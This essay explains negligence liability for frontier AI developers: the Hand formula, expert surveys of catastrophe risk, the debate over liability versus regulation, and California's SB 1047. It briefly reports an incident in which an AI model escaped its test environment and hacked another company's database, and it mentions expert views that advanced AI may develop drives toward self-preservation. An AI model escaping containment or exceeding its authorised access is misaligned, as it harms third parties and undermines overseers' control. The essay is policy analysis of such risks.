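# Reasonable-care liability for AI developers: leaving disputed catastrophe risk to the courts

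## Reasonable care, and why disagreement about catastrophe matters to it

Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the same situation. Someone who causes harm by taking less care than that is liable for negligence and has to pay for the harm. Courts in the United States and other common-law countries decide most accident cases this way, whether the defendant is a driver, a surgeon or a landlord. In recent years legislators have tried to extend the same duty to developers of the most capable AI systems, because some experts think these systems could cause deaths or damage on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

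Experts disagree by orders of magnitude about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A legislature that requires reasonable care does not have to pick a probability. The developer decides how careful to be, and after a disaster a judge or jury decides whether that was careful enough. The best-known attempt to pass such a requirement was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against "critical harm". The bill used that term for disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from specified causes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so no court applied it.

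### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is part of tort law, which lets a person who has suffered a wrong sue the wrongdoer for compensation even if the two never had a contract. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a chapter of an open textbook, sets out four elements, and the plaintiff must prove every one:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed a legal obligation to act reasonably.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell short of that standard.
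- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm.
- **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered a loss that a court can compensate.

Causation is the difficult element, and the textbook illustrates it with a two-part accident. David's car veers and hits Sarah. Kevin, who has neglected his faulty brakes for years, then fails to stop at an intersection and hits the ambulance carrying her, and she dies of injuries from the second collision. David caused her death in the sense that without him she would not have been in the ambulance, which lawyers call actual causation. But the law also requires proximate causation, a link between breach and harm that is close and foreseeable enough to make liability fair. An AI developer whose model helps a criminal attack a power grid would be in a position similar to David's, because another person's misconduct would stand between the developer's breach and the harm.

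An ordinary negligence claim requires damage, so it cannot start until somebody has suffered a loss. A reckless driver who gets home without hitting anything is not liable. When there is a loss, the court judges the conduct by the dangers that a reasonable person would have recognised at the time. A careful driver may therefore kill a child who runs into the road and not be negligent, though under strict liability he would still have to pay. A statute can allow pre-harm enforcement, in which a public official takes the developer to court before any harm has occurred.

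### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule. The legislature sets the number in advance, the driver can read it off a sign, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to check compliance. A duty to drive with reasonable care for the conditions is a standard. It states a general obligation and leaves whoever applies it later to decide what it requires.

A rule for AI catastrophe might forbid the release of any model with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, or it might prescribe a list of tests. Either way, someone has to decide before the law takes effect how much risk is too much or which precautions are worth their cost. A standard such as reasonable care leaves that decision until after the developer has acted, so the developer learns exactly what the law required only when a court rules on its conduct.

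### The Hand formula

The most famous account of reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug checked and readjusted its mooring lines, but the lines gave way, and all six barges drifted downriver until a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant, called a bargee, had left 21 hours before it broke loose. The barge's owner sought compensation, and the tug's side replied that the owner had been careless too.

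Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion for the federal appeals court. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, went through a century of decisions about absent bargees, starting with one from 1843, and concluded that they yielded no general rule. He thought none was possible, because the owner's duty depends on three things that change with the place and the hour: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

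B < P × L

P times L is the expected loss, so the test comes to this: a precaution was required if it cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. (Readers who look the case up should know that the copy on the legal website Justia prints the sign the wrong way round. Occidental College's extract from *United States v. Carroll Towing* has it right.)

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He noted that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, but weighed this against the bargee's need to leave the barge at times, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The sinking happened in January, when the days were short, wartime traffic was heavy, and crews were constantly moving barges in and out in a hurry. He held only that, in those circumstances, it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had some excuse. The owner therefore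 bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Most courts don't do the arithmetic either. Judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors answer from experience, trade custom and expert testimony. Justia's editors, commenting on Hand's opinion, call the formula somewhat misleading because each of its three variables can be evaluated in many ways, though they think it is useful for understanding the purpose of negligence law.

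Estimating P informally did little harm in the barge case. Vessels broke from their moorings often enough that a judge who knew the harbour could get P roughly right without writing it down, and he had a century of earlier cases to draw on. A court judging precautions against an AI catastrophe would have no comparable record of accidents or earlier cases.

### A $20 million safeguard

Suppose a developer can buy a safeguard for $20 million before releasing a model. The safeguard would remove the risk of one accident that would cost other people $10 billion. Everyone agrees on both sums and disagrees only about how likely the accident is without the safeguard.

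| Probability of the accident | Expected loss | Does the Hand formula require the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 500 (0.2%) | $20 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | Yes |

The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss. An engineer who puts the chance at one in a million would conclude that the safeguard costs 2,000 times what it saves on average, and that no reasonable company would buy it. A critic who puts it at one in a hundred would conclude that the company was negligent, because it refused to spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. They can agree on the price, the damage and the law, and still disagree about whether the law required the safeguard, so the answer depends on whose probability the court uses.

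People can still agree about some precautions. If the engineer and the critic hold the most extreme views on either side, both would demand a safeguard against this accident that cost less than $10,000, and neither would demand one that cost more than $100 million. The disputed range in between probably includes most of the precautions a developer and its critics would argue about, such as extra months of testing or tighter security against theft of the model.

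Few safeguards remove a risk entirely, and the formula includes just the part of the risk that a precaution removes. If the $20 million precaution only halved the danger, the break-even probability would double to 0.4%.

### How far apart the experts are

Some of the most recent figures come from the monthly surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their standing panel consists of experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and members of the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that a catastrophe involving AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, and AI remains a capable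 assistant to human workers, the median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the median expert's figures were 1% and 10%.

If those 2030 figures are used in the safeguard example, purely as arithmetic, the expected loss is $8 million at 0.08%, so the developer may skip the safeguard, and $100 million at 1%, so the developer must buy it. Even one panel's median forecasts therefore lead to opposite results, depending on how fast AI advances. A median also doesn't show how far apart the individual panellists are. In their written reasons, the forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything so large could happen.

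The same wave included a question about a lesser event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Juries come from the public, which was the least worried of the three groups on this question.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, got much higher numbers from a different group. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts who knew the area estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100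 billion in financial loss. If governments and companies carried on as before, the average probability of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, and the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

Much of the gap between 21.5% and 0.08% comes from differences in the questions. A million deaths is a far lower threshold than a tenth of humanity, and a purely financial disaster could qualify in one survey but not the other. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold near 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The choice of experts also matters. The 272 were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The averages also don't show the disagreement within the group. Even after three rounds of reading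 each other's arguments, the experts' sharpest disagreement about severity was over how much probability to give to catastrophe.

Experts disagree about catastrophe partly because they differ on what an advanced AI would be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of belief. Those in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The survey's percentages are rough, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers. Field did not ask for probabilities, but he cites two extremes. The computer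 scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks it is effectively zero.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to one version of the question, which asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. Before the event in the paper's title, held at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a close variant of this question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, which suggests that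 such events attract people who already think the risk is high.

Worry has since spread inside the industry. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, and a court could not derive a probability from it. An estimate from a developer's own staff, however, bears on what the company knew. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, September 2026) covers one such estimate, which a senior researcher gave after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.

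Still, a lawyer could not take P from any of these surveys, because they cover AI as a whole, across every developer, while the Hand formula concerns one company's decision to leave out one precaution. Saeri and colleagues came closest. They asked their question again, this time assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. That drop is an estimate of how much precautions reduce the risk, which is the kind of quantity the formula requires, but it combines everyone's precautions, and the survey did not specify what they were. For the $20 million safeguard, expert witnesses would have to build a much narrower estimate, partly from tests of the model in question and partly from a general view of how such systems fail, on which Field's two camps start from opposite positions.

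## Deciding whether to leave the risk judgment to courts

In the summer of 2024, California's legislators had to choose between a bill that set requirements for AI developers in advance and one that mostly made them liable after harm occurred. SB 1047, as it then stood, would have required each covered developer to write a safety and security protocol, a plan describing how it tests for and prevents critical harm. The state could have sued over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred. On 23 July, the AI company Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support the bill if legislators replaced most of this pre-harm enforcement with liability for actual catastrophes.

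### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic agreed with the bill's supporters that AI would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm, and that companies had too little incentive to prevent it. It disagreed with them about who should choose the precautions. Its argument has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which precautions prevent an AI catastrophe, because best practice is still a matter of original research.
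2. A state that prescribes precautions now will probably get some of them wrong, and may lock the industry into them.
3. Developers know their own systems best and can change their precautions quickly as they learn.
4. A developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to look for the precautions that work.

The company concluded that the state should require developers to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but let them decide what it contains. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

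Anthropic's evidence for the first premise was its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a document much like the protocols in the bill, and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because the bill would have regulated it, though the liability it was proposing would have done so too.

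All four premises are about which precautions work. The dispute over how likely a catastrophe is comes up in a remark that "honest skeptics" could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". The legal peril is real because reasonable care is an objective standard, so a developer's sincere belief that a catastrophe was impossible would be no excuse if a reasonable company would have thought otherwise. But if a sceptical developer is wrong, most of the losses fall on people who never agreed to its estimate, and damages compensate them only as far as the developer can pay.

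Anthropic expected best practice to become clearer within a few years. In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August after legislators had adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It added that prescriptive rules could make more sense in perhaps two or three years, when the industry would know better what worked. The two-year mark passed in August 2026.

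In September 2024, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, because the understanding of AI safety was at an early stage and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He has since changed his mind. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that the understanding is still at an early stage but the capabilities are now emerging. He cites OpenAI's report in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and an incident in which another OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a different company's database. He now wants independent inspectors with legal power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. Anthropic's premises are a much weaker argument against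 state inspection than against state-dictated precautions, because an inspector can find out whether a company has looked for a danger without knowing the best way to remove it.

### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

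Frontier AI developers know far more than any agency about what their models can do, which seems to favour liability. But while a company that has tested its model knows how much help it gives with making a pathogen, a government may know more about how many people would use that help. Liability can also discourage testing because, as Ramakrishnan points out, a worrying result can later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the risk. Outsiders would struggle to notice that a test had been skipped. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says AI development is so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to check companies' safety claims, and proposes compulsory documentation and independent audits. A court can order a company to hand over its records only if the company kept them.

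Ability to pay favours regulation for the largest disasters, which would bankrupt any developer.

The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit also tends to favour regulation, because victims may be unable to prove which model did the damage. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack carried out with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer might have had a record of the attack if the attacker had used the model through its servers, but it may have none if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. A developer that cares only about lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a court that traces the attack to the model can treat the choice of release as careless.

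Liability costs less to enforce than regulation. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates this with restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a fire that would do $100,000 of damage from 4% to 1%. This reduces the expected loss by $3,000, so the sprinklers are worth installing. An inspector who visits every restaurant to check for sprinklers spends $500 on each. A court also spends $500 per check, but it checks only after a fire. If the threat of damages has persuaded owners to install sprinklers, the expected cost of checking is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

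The saving is large because there are many restaurants and few fires. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the harm at stake. Suppose inspections cost $10 million a year for each of ten developers. They would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, or the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by one in 10,000. Whether they would cut it that much depends on how likely such an accident is, which experts dispute. To isolate the effect of cost, Shavell also assumes that companies can pay damages and that courts make no mistakes. He says that inability to pay and the difficulty of proving causation are reasons to use regulation as well as liability.

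Shavell had already concluded in 1984 that society should leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulate activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. AI catastrophe looks more like the hazards he would regulate, except that regulators know unusually little about it. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), addresses that difficulty by assuming that regulators misjudge risks and that companies sometimes escape suit or cannot pay. Under those assumptions, either system can turn out worse than the other, and using both is generally better than relying on one.

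### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the effort involved in rules and standards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to investigate the problem and decide what to require. A standard takes little work to enact, but everyone subject to it must then work out what it probably requires, and a court must do so again in each case. Rules therefore make more sense for situations that arise often. If a million drivers a year use the same junction, it is worth setting the speed limit once. If a situation is rare, or no two instances are alike, much of the effort of writing rules goes into cases that never arise.

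Frontier AI suits a legal standard better than detailed rules. A few companies release a few models a year, each model differs from the last, and a rule about testing methods could be obsolete within months. Interpreting a standard requires legal advice, but that costs little compared with a training run of $100 million or more.

People can predict what a standard like reasonable care requires only after courts have applied it many times. Judges have decided so many road accident cases that drivers and insurers can predict most results. Critical harm from AI may not happen for decades, and the first incident could be the worst. Until then, developers would have to choose precautions for each new model with no ruling to consult, and that uncertainty can lead a company to take too much care or too little.

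Lawsuits over smaller harms could partly clarify what reasonable care requires. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. A judgment in that case might help establish how much testing is reasonable, though it would probably offer little guidance on bioweapons or cyberattacks. The parties may settle first. As Ramakrishnan notes, in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases about harm to teenagers, and a settlement leaves no ruling on reasonable care.

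### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Two months before Anthropic's first letter, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, proposed a modest role for the courts, with tort law filling the gap until proper regulation arrived and supporting it afterwards. They said tort law adapts case by case and is harder for companies to lobby than a single agency, but that if forced to choose, "we should probably choose" regulation. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) replied that August in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability makes them pay.

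| Point in dispute | van der Merwe and colleagues | Weil |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge, and many expert witnesses have ties to the industry | Regulators face the same problem earlier, with less evidence |
| Speed | Cases can take years or decades, and most settle | Legislation can fix the liability rules in advance, and companies respond to the liability they expect |
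| Overconfident developers | Everyone needs minimum precautions, whatever their own view of the risk | Compulsory insurance would add a more cautious judge of the risk, the insurer |
| Very large harms | Damages cannot exceed what the company has | Punitive damages after smaller accidents could cover the risk of larger ones |
| Innovation | Strict liability could discourage socially valuable work | It discourages only work whose risks exceed its benefits, and subsidies can reward the benefits |
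| Harms outside tort law | Election interference needs regulation | Agrees, and adds the harm that follows when one company's release makes its rivals hurry |

Weil's answers on speed, overconfidence and very large harms all depend on changes to the law, most of which he would have a legislature make. He says his case is not an argument for judge-made law. He also prefers strict liability to negligence, which he says would only make developers adopt well-established safety practices, when the greater need is for practices that nobody has invented yet. If he is right, Anthropic's first premise undermines its conclusion, because a duty of reasonable care would require the least of developers while best practice is unsettled.

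Weil says that his opponents concede this point about negligence. They had in fact written that negligence can push companies beyond what regulation requires, but their example was a company that ignores an existing industry standard, where someone has already worked out the precaution. Ramakrishnan has since given a stronger answer, which is that courts can find a company negligent for releasing a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If an AI developer argues that no known safeguard would have prevented the harm, a plaintiff can therefore reply that it should not have released the model. This gives developers a reason to invent safeguards, since without them releasing any model may be negligent. No court has yet applied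 this reasoning to an AI catastrophe, so the incentive depends on developers predicting that one will.

### Whether deferral avoids choosing a probability

Legislators who leave the probability to a court still have to decide whom the law covers and which harms count. Anthropic objected to prescriptive rules but kept the bill's thresholds. The duty would apply to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the special liability would apply to mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Leaving out cheaper models implies that they are too unlikely to cause such harm to justify the burden. For example, if a protocol costs $2 million a year and the harm is $500 million, the exemption makes economic sense only if the protocol would cut the yearly chance of that harm by less than 0.4 percentage points.

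Penalties involve a similar choice. In the example of the $20 million safeguard against a $10 billion accident, the break-even probability was 0.2%. If the legislature caps what a developer can owe at $1 billion, a developer that looks only at its own costs will buy the safeguard only if it thinks the chance of the accident is above 2%. The cap raises the developer's threshold tenfold, even though the statute doesn't specify a probability.

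Anthropic would also have let the state act against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety" before any harm occurred. A judge deciding whether a risk is imminent has to estimate how likely an accident is before one happens.

Meanwhile, the developer has to act on some estimate of the risk when it decides whether to release a model. Suppose five companies with similar models consider the same safeguard, and their engineers put the chance of the accident at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%. With no cap on damages, the three companies with the highest estimates buy the safeguard and the other two do not, although the five estimates average more than 0.9%. Those two may know that a court would find them negligent, but this makes no difference to the company at 0.01%, which expects damages of only $1 million because it thinks it will almost certainly never be in court. van der Merwe and colleagues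 compare this to the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to go to the bidder who has most overestimated the value of the prize. Under liability alone, the companies that push ahead fastest may be those that most underrate the danger. These companies are Anthropic's honest sceptics, so leaving them free to follow their own estimates is a weakness of the scheme as well as an argument for it.

The best argument for waiting is that a court will know more. Weil says that every policy on AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury is better placed to make one because by then a particular system has failed in a particular way. A simple calculation supports his claim. The engineer put the chance of an accident at one in a million, and the critic put it at one in a hundred. If an observer starts out 99% confident that the engineer is right, a single accident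 should leave the observer about 99% confident in the critic, because an accident is 10,000 times more likely if the critic is right.

A court in a negligence case cannot simply adopt that new estimate, because it judges the developer by what was foreseeable before the accident. What the accident reveals is evidence of carelessness only if proper testing would have revealed it earlier. Even if testing would not have, the next developer can learn from the accident and has less excuse for overlooking the risk.

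Some accidents would leave no later developers for a court ruling to influence. Weil accepts that a catastrophe could be so disruptive that the legal system no longer functions, which is why he wants courts to penalise near misses heavily. He also accepts that this approach fails if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be unlikely. For a disaster on the scale of human extinction, liability can influence a developer only through earlier, smaller cases. If there are none, the only estimate of the risk that anyone applies is the developer's own.

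### The accountability objection

Some political scientists argue that legislatures leave hard questions to courts to protect themselves politically. In *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty* (1993), Mark Graber argued that elected politicians often invite judges to settle disputes that would split their own parties, and took slavery, antitrust and abortion as his examples. George Lovell made a similar argument about American labour law in *Legislative Deferrals* (2003). He argued that Congress put deliberately ambiguous language into statutes such as the Clayton Act of 1914, which let politicians claim credit with workers while judges decided what the law would do and took the blame.

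A reasonable-care bill lets legislators avoid saying how much risk the public should bear, so one who expects a catastrophe within five years and one who thinks the idea is science fiction can both vote for it. Expert witnesses may be able to address how likely a catastrophe is, but how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI is a political question, and voters cannot remove a jury whose answer they dislike. The answer may also vary from state to state. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect differences like those over gun manufacturers, whose liability for mass shootings depends on where the victims sue.

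Defenders of deferral can reply that courts would face this question anyway. As van der Merwe and colleagues stress, the ordinary duty of reasonable care already applies to AI developers, with no new statute needed. Even without SB 1047, a California jury could have had to decide whether a developer was careless. A statute that repeats the duty but also specifies which harms matter and requires companies to publish their plans gives voters more to judge than having no statute would. This answers the objection that legislators are handing over a decision they would otherwise make, but legislators who have a view on how much risk to accept should still state it.

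Courts also have a long record of fitting general duties to new products. Ramakrishnan cites DES, a drug that doctors once gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer in some of their daughters, who often could not tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took. Most of them would have lost under the usual rules of causation, but in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) the California Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Courts also relaxed the proof of causation in asbestos cases for workers who could not show whose fibres had made them ill.

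Courts adapted the law for these victims without a new statute, but they were responding to injuries that had already happened, often many years before. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration, not a court, warned doctors against giving DES to pregnant women, nine years before the *Sindell* ruling on who should pay.

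## Writing the duty: what SB 1047 said

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to Governor Newsom, would have added sections 22602 to 22609 to the state's Business and Professions Code. Section 22602 defined the models and harms the bill covered, section 22603 set out the developer's duties, and section 22606 dealt with enforcement and listed what a court should consider when judging a developer's care.

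### The models and harms it covered

Until 2027, a "covered model" meant one that took both more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The developer had to make a reasonable assessment of the cost, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation.

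The $100 million threshold would have exempted larger and larger models as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million one year and half that a few years later, a developer would then need more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. The agency could not have prevented this, because lowering the number of operations would not bring in a model that cost less than $100 million. The drafters were writing for systems that did not yet exist. The most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the definition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that month, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

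Developers were also responsible for "covered model derivatives", such as copies of the model and versions combined with other software. The definition seems to contain a drafting error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read the bill as keeping the original developer responsible for any version that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a version that a criminal fine-tuned for $1,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A court could probably have held the original developer liable anyway, since the bill also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled".

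A "critical harm" had to belong to one of four groups:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence
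- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. The weapons group also had no money threshold, so a radiological device that killed nobody but made a city centre uninhabitable would have counted only if a court found the harm comparable to the other harms in the bill. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged legislators to vote no, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing. A model that ran a phishing campaign largely by itself could have qualified, but only if the campaign did damage on the scale of the other harms.

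The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The drafters took three attempts to write this exclusion. In the spring, the bill covered only harms that would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. In June the committee proposed excluding information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", and in August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the ordinary-person standard. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that if a model combined obscure virology papers into a recipe for a bioweapon, the developer should not escape liability because an expert could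 have found the same papers.

Two further exclusions concerned causation. The developer was not responsible if its model had not materially contributed to the software that did the damage, or if its own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled the harm. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm anyway.

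### Where reasonable care came in

The phrase "reasonable care" appears five times in section 22603. Three of these concern the period before training:

- The safety and security protocol had to specify protections that would fulfil the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.
- The protocol had to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether the model, or its derivatives, posed such a risk.
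- The developer had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks.

The other two applied before the developer released the model or used it internally for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against critical harm and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. A company that used a dangerous model only to write its own software would therefore have owed the same care as one that sold access.

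The requirement about the protocol's protections refers to "the developer's duty" as if that duty already existed. In Lawfare, law professor Bryan Choi called this wording a step towards negligence liability for AI developers, but added that courts could allow such claims without waiting for legislation.

Other parts of section 22603 were rules that a careful developer could still break. A developer had to be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control, follow its protocol as written, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill therefore combined rules that fixed the paperwork and deadlines in advance with a standard for judging whether the precautions were adequate.

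### The ban on release

Section 22603(c), which did not mention care, prohibited a developer from releasing a model or using it for most internal purposes if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

An earlier version told developers to "refrain from" such a release. The Assembly committee consulted a dictionary, concluded that "refrain" arguably required developers only to try their best not to release the model, and substituted a flat prohibition. The committee's wording applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause a critical harm, and the final text changed "can" to "will". The change matters because many capable models can contribute to a disaster in some circumstances, and "will" directs a court to consider how likely the disaster is.

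The ban and the duties of care could lead to different results. If a developer knows that its model is dangerous and no adequate safeguard exists, it might use every reasonable safeguard and still be forbidden to release the model. Negligence law can also forbid release, as the Pennsylvania court did for drugs in *Lance v. Wyeth*, but the bill made the prohibition explicit.

The ban is harder to apply when a model has a hidden flaw. Suppose thorough testing puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but a defect that no reasonable test would have found makes it one in a hundred. The developer has taken reasonable care, but it may still have broken the ban, because the bill did not specify whether "risk" means the risk a reasonable company would have estimated or the actual risk. On the second reading, the ban comes close to strict liability. The sponsors' summary supports the first,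 since it explains an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". However, that explanation is circular and doesn't help determine how much risk is too much. A drafter who wants the first reading should write that the ban applies to risks the developer knew or should have known about.

### The four considerations

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, and made all of them "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of a developer's protocol would not have decided a case by itself. The list applied only to the duties of care, so a court applying the ban on release would have had no such list.

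Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of the bill, had understood Anthropic's July proposal to mean that the protocol would largely settle liability. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he objected that the final text made the protocol only one of many things for a jury to weigh, and feared that this would amount to strict liability. He was right that the bill contained no safe harbour. But the "not conclusive" wording also protects the public from a company that writes an impressive document and then ignores a danger the document left out.

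Section 22603 specified what a safety protocol had to contain, including a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, so a court could easily have checked whether a part was missing. Judging whether the contents were good enough would have been harder, because the bill's standard was circular. The protocol had to describe protections that would amount to reasonable care, and the court had to judge reasonable care partly by the quality of the protocol. Expert witnesses would have had to supply a measure of quality from outside the bill.

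**Whether the developer followed its protocol.** This is the easiest of the four to judge, because the protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check them. If a company promised six weeks of testing and did one, its own records would probably show it. The bill did not settle how much a departure should count if it was unrelated to the accident, or if engineers had a good safety reason for it. A company could also reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Mowshowitz gives the example of a protocol in which Meta commits to laughing at safety, which he says would meet the bill's definition of a protocol but fail the requirements for its contents.

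**How it compared with other developers' protocols.** A court would have had to consider whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with "comparably powerful models". It would have had protocols to compare because the bill required each developer to publish its own, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and public safety. But a developer could match its rivals and still be careless if they were all careless. The comparison would also have helped least with new dangers, because the first developer to build a model with a new and dangerous ability might have no rival with a comparable model.

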